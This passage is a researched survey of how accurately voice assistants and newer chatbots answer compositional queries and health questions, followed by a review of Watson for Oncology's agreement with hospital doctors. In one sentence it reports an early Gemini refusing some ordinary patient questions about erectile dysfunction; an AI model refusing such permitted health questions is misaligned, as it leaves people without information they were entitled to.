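Siri gained nearly 16 points in the second test, Google Assistant about 18 and Alexa about four. The questions were no shorter than before, and the share with three or more properties doubled. But they were more ordinary, because the workers were no longer trying to use properties from a list.

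Xu and colleagues explain that the companies had tuned their assistants for popular requests, which the assistants could often answer with limited understanding. For example, the assistants returned nearby restaurants by default. Most people who ask for a restaurant want one nearby, so the default is usually right even when the assistant has not understood the words about location.

Schema2QA had no such defaults, and its score fell by ten points. The team attributes this to the wider vocabulary of the unprompted questions, but their length probably mattered too. Schema2QA's average scores for questions with one, two and three or more properties, weighted by how common each kind was in each test, predict a fall of about six points, more than half of the actual one.

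The second test better reflects what an ordinary user would have experienced in 2020, though the first is stronger evidence of whether the assistants could parse questions. Someone with typical needs could have used Siri for months without noticing how often it ignored part of a question.

#### Ten examples

The paper also lists ten questions about restaurants, people and hotels. Schema2QA answered all ten, Google Assistant two, and Alexa and Siri one each. The paper doesn't present these questions as a random sample, so the totals are weak evidence of overall accuracy, but the individual results are informative.

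Alexa and Siri found the highest-rated Chinese restaurant in Hawaii, a request that combines two filters and a superlative. Neither they nor Google Assistant could give the distance to the closest restaurant with at least four stars. Google Assistant could answer who had graduated from Stanford and won a Nobel prize, but not who had worked for both Google and Amazon. The two questions have the same structure, so the results probably differ because web pages list a university's Nobel laureates, while few people have published a list of everyone who has worked at both companies.

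### Ten graded questions about films

In *A Comparative Survey of Recent Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Affolter, Stockinger and Bernstein (2019) designed ten questions, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest, that each pose a different difficulty. They mainly wanted to compare 24 systems that translate ordinary language into database queries, but they also put the questions to Google's search engine, Siri and the film website IMDb.

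| Question | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Who directed *Inglourious Basterds*? | Look up one fact about one film |
| 2. Films with a rating above 9 | Make a numerical comparison |
| 3. Brad Pitt's films from 2000 until 2010 | Combine an actor with a range of dates |
| 4. The film that grossed most | Find a maximum |
| 5. All drama and comedy films | Recognise that "and" means "or" here |
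| 6. All great films | Apply a definition of "great", such as a rating of at least 8 |
| 7. The best film of each genre | Find a separate maximum for every genre |
| 8. Horror films that are not Japanese | Handle a negation |
| 9. Films with a higher rating than *Sin City* | Find that film's rating first, then compare |
| 10. Films with the same genres as *Sin City* | Compare two complete sets of genres |

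Google did best of the three. The survey counted Google's answer as correct only if it appeared in the featured snippet at the top of the page or in the panel of facts at the side. Google gave the director of *Inglourious Basterds* in a snippet. When asked for films with a rating above 9, it showed a snippet listing the top 250 dramas, which left out the rating condition and added a genre that wasn't in the question. The first website in the ordinary results contained the right answer.

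Siri could handle only simple lookups and filters. It had trouble with the Brad Pitt question because the years came without exact dates. For most of the ten questions, instead of answering, it replied that it could search by title, actor, director or category. The user learned that Siri had not understood and what to try instead, whereas someone who glanced at Google's list of dramas might have mistaken it for an answer.

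IMDb could not give a precise answer even to the first question, because it matched keywords instead of interpreting sentences. It specialises in film data and had the answer, since a visitor could find the director by opening the film's page.

The companies could not have just adopted a solution from research either. Of the 24 systems in the survey, only a few could handle the last three questions, and the two that fully handled them restricted how users could ask. SQUALL required users to know the database's own vocabulary, and SPARKLIS made them build the question by clicking on options. Affolter and colleagues conclude that questions containing another question, like the ninth and tenth, were among the hardest remaining problems.

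The survey used only one question of each kind, so it can't show how often an assistant would fail. A single success or failure is weak evidence because, as the Wolfram Alpha example suggests, a small change of wording might have reversed it. The ratings of the 24 research systems are less direct evidence than the results for Google, Siri and IMDb, because the team took them from published descriptions instead of running the software.

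### How often people ask such questions

Affolter and colleagues also matched real questions to the most similar of their own ten. Of 100 sampled questions that the question-and-answer site Yahoo had labelled as about films, more than 40 resembled the first of the ten, and about 30 were not about films. Of 250 geography questions, about 88% resembled either the first or the fourth. An assistant could do well on lists like these without handling a negation or a question inside a question.

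In Stanford's second test, however, where people wrote whatever questions they liked about restaurants, 142 of the 169 remaining questions (84%) used two or more properties. A request for a nearby Thai restaurant may already use two. Still, people naturally set several conditions when choosing something to eat or buy, and often only one when they are curious about a fact. An assistant's failure rate on compositional questions therefore matters much more for choosing restaurants or products than for looking up facts.

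### The current assistants

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested Gemini, Alexa+ or Siri AI as products on a controlled set of compositional questions and published the scores. The results from 2019 and 2020 don't show how these products would perform, because language models interpret sentences very differently from the intent classifiers used in earlier assistants. The Stanford team put its questions online, so anyone could repeat its test, but they would have to recheck the answers because restaurants and their ratings change.

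The published comparisons of the new products are informal. In June 2026, Grabham tried ten questions on Gemini and a test version of Siri AI (*I asked Apple's new Siri AI and Google Gemini the same 10*, 2026). ChatGPT drafted the questions and Grabham adjusted them. Only one was labelled "multi-step reasoning". The task was to work out when two trains meet if one leaves London at 10:00 at 80 mph and the other leaves Birmingham, 120 miles away, at 11:00 at 100 mph.

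By 11:00 the first train has covered 80 miles, which leaves 40. The trains then close at a combined 180 mph, so they meet after 40/180 of an hour, at about 11:13. The question supplies every number, so it tests multi-step arithmetic, not whether an assistant can find information and apply several conditions to it.

Grabham also compared Siri AI with ChatGPT in July, in *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions*. Jones (2026), in *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple's claims*, repeated Apple's demonstrations with personal data, and Bhutani used Siri AI and Gemini side by side for two days. Such reviews can reveal a striking failure, but ten questions or two days of use are not enough to estimate an error rate.

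Saha, Roy and Mitra (2026), in *LiCQA*, describe questions whose answers are spread over several documents as still challenging, and give the example of asking which Christopher Nolan films won an Oscar but not a Golden Globe. They did not test commercial assistants. They designed their system to need little computing power and deliberately left more demanding systems based on newer neural models, such as BERT, out of the comparison. Their results are therefore not evidence that a current assistant would fail.

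*MIST* (2026) reports error rates for Google's Gemini 2.5 models on spoken requests to control devices in a home. When a user asked for a device that the home did not have, all the models chose wrongly more than 70% of the time, often by trying to carry out the request anyway. The models differed much more on ambiguous requests. The smallest, Flash-Lite, failed to recognise 93.3% of them, while the largest, Pro, missed 10.6% of the cases where it should have asked the user to clarify. Acting on a device that doesn't exist resembles recommending a restaurant that fails one of the conditions, since in both cases the assistant should say that nothing matches. The researchers tested the models rather than the Gemini product, which adds its own software and instructions that could make such errors more or less common.

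## Answers to health questions graded by experts

Medical researchers have run many small tests of consumer assistants on questions that patients might ask, such as whether antidepressants cause side effects. Most of these questions are general, unlike the descriptions of individual patients that IBM gave WatsonPaths. Several tests score each step separately, which helps show whether an assistant misheard the question, had no answer or gave a bad one.

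### How the tests work

Researchers typically put a health organisation's list of common questions to several assistants. Two raters compare the replies with the organisation's answers or with an official guideline. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Advice by Voice Assistants on Postpartum Depression*, used 14 questions about depression after childbirth from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists' page for patients. In February 2020 they played recordings of the questions to four assistants, on phones reset to clear any search history, and two doctors graded the replies.

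| Out of 14 questions | Siri | Alexa | Google Assistant | Cortana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard correctly | 14 | 11 | 14 | 13 |
| Answered aloud | 5 | 11 | 7 | 8 |
| Gave appropriate advice | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Alexa failed to recognize three questions but answered all the others, while Siri recognized every question but mostly responded with links. If all the appropriate advice was spoken, between 36% and 43% of each assistant's spoken answers were appropriate, so those answers were about equally good across assistants.

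The doctors judged how well a reply communicated as well as whether it was correct. They looked for three features: a focus on the patient, plain language and, where relevant, guidance on when to seek medical help. To count as "appropriate", a reply had to have each of these features that the College's own answer had. Cortana's description of antidepressants was accurate but failed because it went into their chemistry. The share of factually correct answers was therefore probably higher than the 14% to 29% that counted as appropriate.

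Studies like this one are easier to check than Stone Temple's or Loup's, because they usually print their questions and report how well the raters agreed. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If each rejected 80% of the answers at random, they would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they instead agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.84. The two doctors in the postpartum study reached 0.87. A high kappa shows that the raters applied a rule in the same way, but the rule may still be poor.

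### Hearing the names of drugs

The assistants had much more trouble with the names of medicines than with ordinary words. Palanica, Thommandram and colleagues (2019), in *Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?*, recorded 46 people asking about the 50 drugs that US pharmacies dispensed most often, by brand name and generic name. Palanica and Fossat (2021), in *Medication Name Comprehension of Intelligent Virtual Assistants*, replayed the same recordings to the assistants, so any change in the scores must have come from the software or the devices.

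| Names recognised | Brand, 2019 | Brand, 2021 | Generic, 2019 | Generic, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 91.8% | 86.0% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Siri | 58.5% | 78.4% | 51.2% | 75.0% |
| Alexa | 54.6% | 64.2% | 45.5% | 66.7% |

Palanica and Fossat also give Google Assistant's last figure as 84.3%, but 85.1% is the one that fits the overall average they report.

In 2019, Alexa sometimes started to respond while the speaker was still struggling to pronounce a drug name. It also tended to treat a short pause as the end of a word, so that "atorvastatin" became "a tour of staten". The speakers pronounced only 56% of the generic drug names fully correctly. When they did, Google Assistant recognised 95.5% of the names, Siri 73.7% and Alexa 66.7%, so mispronunciation explains some of the errors but not all.

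Twelve of the speakers had non-Canadian accents. In 2019, Alexa recognised 42% of the names they said, compared with 53% for the other speakers, and Siri recognised 49% compared with 57%. The gap for Google Assistant was small enough to be due to chance. By 2021, accent no longer had a significant effect on any of the three. However, only one of the twelve had a Chinese accent and two had African accents, so the study can't show that the assistants understood any particular accent well.

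### Answering aloud and citing a source

*Reliability of Commercial Voice Assistants' Responses to Health-Related Questions* (Bérubé, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could get health information without looking at a screen. The team collected 607 questions and asked medical specialists how often patients raised each one. The final list had ten questions on each of six conditions, including lung cancer, diabetes and stroke. In early 2021 the team asked each assistant all 60 questions on two devices. They did not count "Here is what I found", followed by links on a screen, as an answer.

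The team also recorded where each answer came from. Expert sources included government agencies, medical non-profits and medical journals, but not Wikipedia or commercial sites such as WebMD. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

| | Answered | Expert source, out of answers | Expert source, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 95.0% | 73.7% | 70.0% |
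| Alexa | 75.8% | 60.4% | 45.8% |
| Siri | 20.8% | 8.0% | 1.7% |
| Google search (featured snippets) | 80.0% | 68.8% | 55.0% |

Google Assistant was clearly the most useful of the three for someone who could not use a screen. But Bérubé and colleagues did not check whether the answers were right, which cannot be judged from the source alone. A passage from a government website can be out of date or answer a slightly different question, and one from Wikipedia can be correct.

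Whether an assistant answered directly could also depend on the kind of question. Sossenheimer, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Voice Assistants' Responses to Questions About the COVID-19 Vaccine*, asked people across the United States to put two questions to their own phones in April 2021 and send in screenshots. Of the 466 people in the analysis, 404 used Siri. 90% got a direct answer to "Is the COVID vaccine safe?", and nearly all of those answers were favourable to vaccination. Only 7% got a direct answer to "Should I get the COVID vaccine?", and the rest got a list of websites.

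The first question asks for a fact and the second for a recommendation, so the companies may have been more cautious about the second. The study included only one question of each kind, which is too few to tell whether this was a general pattern. The users' age, education and ethnicity made no detectable difference to how favourable the answers were. However, 93% of the users had received the vaccine or intended to, so the results are weak evidence of what people who distrusted vaccines would have seen.

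### Whether the answers were correct

In May 2020, Hong, Folcarelli and colleagues asked four assistants "Should I get screened for [type of] cancer?" for 11 types of cancer (*Voice Assistants and Cancer Screening*, 2021). Two investigators questioned each assistant separately, which gave 22 replies per assistant. They compared the replies with the guidelines of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel.

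Google Assistant's spoken answers were accurate 64% of the time and Cortana's 45%. Siri gave no spoken answers, so a blind person would have got nothing from it. Of the first three web pages that each assistant displayed, 67% to 70% were accurate, so a person who could read the screen would have done about as well with Siri as with Google Assistant.

Alexa replied "Hm, I don't know that" to every question. The team recorded this as a failure to understand, although Alexa may have recognized every word but had no answer.

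The correct answers were less clear-cut than they would be for questions about dates or capital cities. For six of the 11 cancers, the guidelines either recommended against screening people without symptoms or made no recommendation because there was too little evidence. Hong acknowledged in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Are Voice Assistants a Reliable Source of Health Information?* (2021) that experts disagree about the right starting age for some kinds of screening, so an answer that the team marked wrong could have agreed with another medical body. But some of the sources were plainly weak, including the lifestyle sites popsugar.com and mensjournal.com.

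In *Evaluating Smart Assistant Responses for Accuracy and Misinformation Regarding Human Papillomavirus Vaccination*, Ferrand, Hockensmith and colleagues (2020) were mainly concerned with false information. They asked smart assistants ten questions about the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. Some questions were based on common fears, such as whether the vaccine causes autism. The team graded every result on the first page of each response.

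| | Results graded | Accurate | Contained misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 61 | 54% | 26% |
| Siri | 36 | 72% | 6% |
| Alexa | 6 | 67% | 0% |

Nearly half of Cortana's results were videos. One false claim in the study was that the vaccine was proven to have killed 32 women. The differences in misinformation were statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy were not.

Alexa's 67% accuracy means that four of its six answers were accurate. It gave at most one answer per question, so it answered only four of the ten questions accurately. Google Assistant answered none of the ten, so Ferrand and colleagues left it out of the comparison. That makes sense in a study of misinformation, but the comparison therefore omits the assistant that answered the fewest questions.

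### COVID-19 vaccines in Portuguese

Nearly all these tests were in English, but Figueiredo, de Melo and Goes (2022), in *Evaluating Voice Assistants' Responses to COVID-19 Vaccination in Portuguese*, translated 15 questions from the World Health Organization's website into Brazilian Portuguese. Two computing graduates, neither of them a clinician, asked each assistant all 15 questions and compared the replies with the organisation's answers.

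Google Assistant scored 76.7% for accuracy, Siri 26.7%, Alexa and Samsung's Bixby 23.3% each, and Cortana 6.7%. These scores are shares of the available points, with two points for a fully correct reply and one for a partly correct reply. Google Assistant's score corresponds to 46 of 60 points for its 30 replies, which could have come from as few as 16 fully correct replies, with the other 14 partly correct, or as many as 23, with none partly correct. Between 53% and 77% of its replies were thus fully correct. The same calculation gives a range of 0% to 27% for Siri.

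Bixby understood every Portuguese question on the first attempt and always gave an answer, but only 20% of its answers were directly relevant.

The assistants' responses also varied with the person asking. Siri gave the two raters, a 23-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, the same response only 35% of the time, while Google Assistant did so 69% of the time. Figueiredo and colleagues attribute this to the male and female voices, but with only two speakers they could not separate the effect of sex from other differences in how the two spoke. They also did not ask the same questions in English, so the study doesn't show how much worse the assistants were in Portuguese.

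### Why the rankings disagree

Google Assistant did best in several of these tests, but not in *Responses of Conversational Agents to Health and Lifestyle Prompts* (Kocaballi, Quiroz and colleagues, 2020). In June 2018, the team tested five assistants, three of them on two devices each, with 30 questions and statements. Siri on an iPhone responded appropriately to 19 (63%), while Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri on Apple's HomePod speaker did so for 9 to 13.

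Fourteen of the 30 prompts were *safety-critical*, such as "I am having a heart attack" and "I want to commit suicide". An appropriate response to these had to recommend a health professional or service and give contact details. For the other 16, the response only had to contain relevant information.

Siri's lead came mostly from the safety-critical prompts, where it responded appropriately to nine of the 14. On the 12 prompts about diet, drinking, exercise and smoking, Google Assistant on a phone gave eight appropriate responses and Siri gave seven.

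The device affected the results at least as much as the company did. Siri responded appropriately to seven of the 12 lifestyle prompts on an iPhone but to none on a HomePod. Google Assistant responded appropriately to eight on a phone and four on a speaker. Bérubé and colleagues did not count anything that appeared only on a screen, which excluded most of what Siri provided.

However, Siri did well on a smart speaker in a later test. In *Voice Assistants as Consultants for Male Patients with Sexual Dysfunction*, Napolitano, Barone and colleagues (2023) put 75 questions to three smart speakers in October 2022. They report that Siri "recognised" 83% of the questions, meaning it gave an answer, good or bad. Apple may have improved Siri since early 2021, the questions may have suited it better, or the looser scoring rule may have raised its score.

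| Study | What counted | Google Assistant | Siri | Alexa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bérubé and colleagues | Spoken answer from an expert source | 70% | 2% | 46% |
| Hong and colleagues | Accurate spoken answer | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | Points for accuracy, in Portuguese | 77% | 27% | 23% |
| Yang and colleagues | Appropriate advice | 21% | 14% | 29% |
| Kocaballi and colleagues | Relevant information or a referral | 30% to 43% | 63% (iPhone) | 30% to 43% |
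| Napolitano and colleagues | Any answer | 74% | 83% | 64% |

The assistant that answers the most questions may still answer them poorly. Napolitano and colleagues rated three assistants on seven qualities across five groups of questions. Of the 105 average scores, 54% were low, 44% intermediate and 2% high. These are percentages of averages, not of individual answers. Most of the low scores were for a lack of empathy, weak sources or no referral to other help. On the other four qualities, which included scientific correctness and completeness, only 15 of 60 averages were low.

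Wording also affected the results. Kocaballi's team tested nine prompts from an earlier study, along with reworded versions. The assistants responded appropriately to 55% of the originals but only 38% of the reworded versions. Seven of the eight combinations of assistant and device gave an appropriate response to "I was raped", but only four did for "Someone raped me". The companies may have prepared responses to particular phrases, perhaps after the earlier study drew attention to them. If so, a test that reused only the original prompts would have made the assistants look safer than they were.

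### How little 14 questions can settle

Siri gave appropriate advice on two of the 14 postpartum questions (14%), and Alexa on four. Yang and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 32.6% for Siri, meaning that underlying success rates in that range are reasonably consistent with its result. Alexa's interval is 5.9% to 52.2%. The two ranges overlap so much that the test can't show which assistant was better.

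The published intervals come from a formula that works poorly with so few questions. For Siri, it gives a lower limit below zero, which the paper rounds up to zero. Siri's true rate cannot be zero, because it gave appropriate advice twice. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, is about 4% to 40% for Siri and 12% to 55% for Alexa.

A test of this size can miss even large differences. Alexa answered 11 questions aloud and Siri five, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the true rates of appropriate advice were 14% and 29%, a test would need about 125 questions per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

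The test does support the more modest conclusion that none of the four assistants was a reliable source of advice on this subject by the doctors' standard, since even the top of Alexa's range is only a little above half. The team also points out that for nine of the 14 questions, at least one assistant gave appropriate advice. That is little help to a patient, who would have to ask all four and know which reply to believe.

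### When people ask in their own words

A worried person may leave out important information that a prepared question would include. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) gave 54 members of the public written scenarios about medicines and emergencies. The participants questioned Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in their own words, then said what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist judged the worst harm that those actions could cause.

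In one scenario, a person who takes the opioid painkiller OxyContin for back pain is going out for drinks and wants to know how many are safe. A participant explained this to Siri, which set an alarm called "chronic back pain" for 10 p.m. The participant concluded that it was safe to drink until 10, which the judges rated as potentially fatal.

Participants chose an action in 168 of the 394 tasks. Of those actions, 49 could have caused harm, including 27 that could have caused death.

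| | Tasks | Participant chose an action | Potentially harmful actions | Share of all tasks | Share of chosen actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 21% | 27% |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 16% | 35% |
| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 1% | 18% |

Across all tasks, Siri looks the most dangerous and Alexa the safest, but Alexa usually gave people nothing to act on. Counting only the actions people chose, Google Assistant did worse than Siri, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants said they trusted Siri most, partly because it displayed the words it had recognized and let them choose among websites.

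The researchers analysed 44 of the harmful cases and attributed 13 to the assistant alone, 20 to the user alone and 11 to both. The most common problem was that the user left out a detail, such as another medicine, and the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question. A test with prepared questions would count that reply as correct.

These figures do not estimate how often assistants hurt people in real life, because Bickmore and colleagues deliberately wrote scenarios beyond the assistants' abilities, and participants could not call a doctor or read the label on the bottle.

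### Gemini and the other new assistants

No study appears to have graded health answers from Alexa+ or Siri AI. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025) watched 27 people look for health information with Alexa, ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google's search results. They studied how people use and judge these tools, so they do not give an error rate. Researchers have tested Gemini more than any other successor, usually by grading its written answers.

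In *Comparison of the accuracy and reliability of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini*, Gemini answered 71.8% of questions about HIV completely correctly. Another 14.7% of its answers were correct but inadequate, 10.3% were misleading and 3.2% were completely wrong. It did much better on questions from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (88.4%) than on questions based on clinical guidelines (35.4%). The older studies drew heavily on questions that health organisations publish for patients, so a similar test today could overstate Gemini's accuracy on more technical questions.

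Newer versions still make mistakes. According to *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, four of 11 answers about a wrist injury from Gemini 3.5 Flash contained something inaccurate or misleading, as did four of 11 from Microsoft's Copilot. None of the answers from ChatGPT 5.5 or the search assistant Perplexity did. With so few questions, Gemini's true error rate could be from about 15% to 65%. None of the answers from any of the four assistants met the study's definition of potentially harmful advice.

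Omitting information has become a more prominent problem than refusing to answer. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* graded five models' answers against medical guidelines on a scale from 0 to 3. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 2.63, and Gemini scored lowest, at 1.49. None of the models contradicted the guidelines or gave harmful advice, but Gemini often omitted key information. An early version of Gemini refused to answer some of the questions in *Quality of Chatbot Responses to the Most Popular Questions Regarding Erectile Dysfunction*.

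Evidence is mixed on how well assistants cite sources. In *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, a study of cancer surgery, Gemini consistently gave genuine references, while ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok gave none. But in *Readability, reliability and quality of responses generated by ChatGPT, gemini, and perplexity*, which asked about pain, Gemini and ChatGPT both scored poorly for reliability. Perplexity scored higher because it named its sources, with their authors and dates. Models may also cite sources only when asked, so a small change in the instructions can alter the result.

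The assistants' answers are still weak on plain language, one of the things the doctors looked for in the postpartum study. In the wrist study, Gemini's typical answer scored at a US eleventh-grade reading level (about age 16 or 17) on a standard formula, while the study's target was sixth grade (about age 11 or 12).

The rankings also conflict. In *Quality and Readability of ChatGPT and Gemini Responses to Patient Questions*, five dermatologists who did not know which model had written each answer rated ChatGPT above Gemini 2.0 Flash on 40 questions about an acne drug. *Comparative Evaluation of Accuracy, Completeness and Readability of Common Patient Queries* found Gemini more accurate than ChatGPT on dental questions. In *The readability and quality paradox*, which used 28 questions about child health, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first for quality and Grok ranked first for reliability. The topics,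 model versions and rating scales differ, so none of these results establishes a general winner.

Estimates of how often the new assistants give dangerous advice vary widely. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues that tested four chatbots, including Gemini, on questions from patients seeking advice. The share of unsafe responses ranged from 5% to 13% across the chatbots. The wrist and bladder cancer studies found no harmful advice, but they used few questions. People asking for general information about a condition are also less likely to receive dangerous advice than people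 asking what to do.

*Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* notes that most evaluations of language models on health have been in English, as were those of the older assistants. A good score in English is therefore weak evidence of how well Gemini would answer the 15 vaccine questions in Portuguese.

Most of these tests also use complete, carefully written questions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* warns that models that do well on medical tests do not necessarily help their users, and cites a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it. A patient who forgets to mention a blood thinner could get a fluent answer that doesn't account for it, unless the assistant asks what other medicines they take.

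## Hospital experience with Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients, was the IBM medical product furthest along in hospital use. There was no answer key for treatment decisions, so hospitals mostly measured how often its recommendations matched their own doctors' choices. The rate was about 33% at one Danish hospital, as high as 96% for some cancers elsewhere, and below 33% in a few small groups of patients.

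### What hospitals bought

By September 2017, about three years after IBM began selling Watson for Oncology, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it, but only two American hospitals had adopted it. These figures come from *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the health news site STAT that appeared in Scientific American. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

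Watson for Oncology took patients' details as input, not questions in ordinary language. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in these details, then clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson". The breast cancer version used 270 attributes, such as tumour features and earlier treatments (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021, *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*). Watson then displayed treatments in green for "recommended", orange for "for consideration" and red for "not recommended".

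STAT found that Watson for Oncology's recommendations came entirely from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who decided which treatments suited which patients, although an IBM sales representative claimed the system could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. At a training session for bladder cancer, three of the doctors worked through scenarios with five IBM engineers. In one scenario, the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, and there was little evidence to favour any option. "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," one of the doctors said, but they had to pick a colour anyway. Later sessions used the hospital's real cases, from which Watson learned the doctors' treatment preferences rather than which patients lived longer.

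Watson also searched medical literature, but only for studies to display alongside its recommendations, and the studies did not always match the recommendations. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast cancer surgeon, said Watson sometimes recommended a type of drug called a taxane for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. It supported this with a study of patients whose cancer had spread there, and could not explain why.

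Some research papers give published guidelines a larger role. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* (2018) describes a system that selected treatments from consensus guidelines and refined the selection through Sloan Kettering's training. Either way, Watson for Oncology did not work out its recommendations by reading the literature, the way the *Jeopardy!* system worked out its answers from stored text, so its record in hospitals is poor evidence of how accurately Watson originally answered questions. IBM's exam tests, where Watson got 42% of questions about patients right, are more direct evidence.

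IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* (2015) explains that IBM's developers had to learn from how top lung cancer specialists practised because no article or guideline yet contained the right answer for some of the specialists' decisions. Training Watson on seven types of cancer took nearly six years, and the training then had to be kept up to date. Mark Kris, Sloan Kettering's lead trainer, told STAT that one conference presentation had changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week, and that Watson could not change that fast.

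### How often Watson agreed with doctors

*Concordance* is the share of cases in which doctors chose a treatment that Watson rates as acceptable. Some researchers count only Watson's green options as acceptable, while others also count the orange ones. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined seven studies that reported every category.

| Watson's rating of the treatment the doctors chose | Cases | Share |
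|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 959 | 55.2% |
| For consideration | 503 | 28.9% |
| Not recommended | 166 | 9.6% |
| Not covered by Watson | 110 | 6.3% |

Concordance in these 1,738 cases is 55% by the strict definition and 84% by the loose one.

Leaving out cases that Watson could not handle also raises the agreement rate. A Chinese study of lung cancer started with 182 patients, excluded 33 whose cases Watson did not support, and reported agreement of 65.8% on the other 149. If the 33 count as failures, the rate is about 54%.

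*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 studies of Watson for Oncology, nearly all from Asia. It reports agreement rates from 23.2%, for 95 South Korean breast cancer patients, to 95.8%, for 24 Chinese ovarian cancer patients, though its data also include a rate of 11.9%, for 42 Chinese stomach cancer patients. Chance accounts for some of the spread in groups this small, but the larger studies also differ widely. Agreement on breast cancer was 93% among 638 patients in India and 56% among 1,977 in China.

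The 33% agreement rate from Denmark does not appear in these reviews because nobody published the study. Rigshospitalet, the Copenhagen hospital, decided not to buy the system. When STAT investigated, all but one of the existing studies had IBM co-authors, came from a paying customer, or both. Wu and colleagues warn that studies with low agreement may be missing from the literature, which would make the published rates too high.

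### Why agreement is not accuracy

Concordance measures how often Watson and the doctors choose the same treatment, so it counts a shared mistake as a success and a better choice by Watson as a failure. It also can't distinguish good advice from advice that doctors simply follow. At a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Their patients may well have received better care as a result, but the high concordance isn't evidence of that.

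Suwanvecho and colleagues avoided part of this problem in a study at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand. They paired the treatment each patient had received in 2017 or 2018 with one that Watson recommended. Where the two differed, a panel of the hospital's cancer specialists judged both without knowing which was Watson's.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same treatment (not reviewed) | 166 |
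| Both acceptable | 53 |
| Only the hospital's treatment acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's treatment acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

Watson and the hospital chose the same treatment in 166 of 313 pairs, or 53%. In the other 147, the panel accepted Watson's choice 72 times (49%) and the hospital's 100 times (68%). If every matching treatment was acceptable, 76% of Watson's choices and 85% of the hospital's were acceptable overall, so judging Watson by agreement alone would have understated its performance by 23 percentage points.

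The panel sometimes preferred Watson's recommendation. For one patient with advanced lung cancer, it thought the targeted drug Watson recommended was more effective than the one the patient had received. But the panel found fault with only Watson's recommendation more than twice as often as with only the hospital's treatment, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In one such case, it considered the chemotherapy Watson recommended too toxic for a 75-year-old.

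The 76% is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. The panel defined "acceptable" as consistent with the hospital's own practices, which favoured the hospital. But the study included only patients for whom Watson's options were available in Thailand, which favoured Watson, and IBM paid for the study. Nobody reviewed the 166 matching treatments, some of which were probably unacceptable too. Practice had changed by the time the panel met in 2019, and the panel found at least one pair in which both treatments were out of date.

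#### Differences in local practice

Agreement also depends on which drugs a country has approved and who pays for them. Wu and colleagues describe a South Korean study of colon cancer in which agreement on metastatic cases fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after national insurance began to cover biologics, a newer group of drugs. Doctors started prescribing them, while Watson still recommended older chemotherapy. Watson's advice was by then out of date, but the earlier 64.2% is weak evidence that its advice had been good, since cost had presumably kept many doctors from prescribing the drugs they preferred.

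In one Chinese study, Watson's recommendations agreed with doctors' for 77% of breast cancer patients who had had surgery but only 27.5% of those whose cancer had spread. About 40% of the disagreements in the second group arose because Watson recommended drugs that China had not yet approved. In the Chinese lung cancer study, the researchers estimated that adding two drugs used in China to Watson's options would have raised agreement from 65.8% to 93.2%.

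Some disagreements had causes other than local custom. Zhou and colleagues mention a lung cancer patient who also had active tuberculosis. The standard treatment that Watson recommended could have spread the tuberculosis and quickly killed the patient, so the doctors treated the infection first. In the Chinese study of 1,977 breast cancer patients, doctors attributed a third of the disagreements to Watson departing from the American guidelines it was supposed to incorporate.

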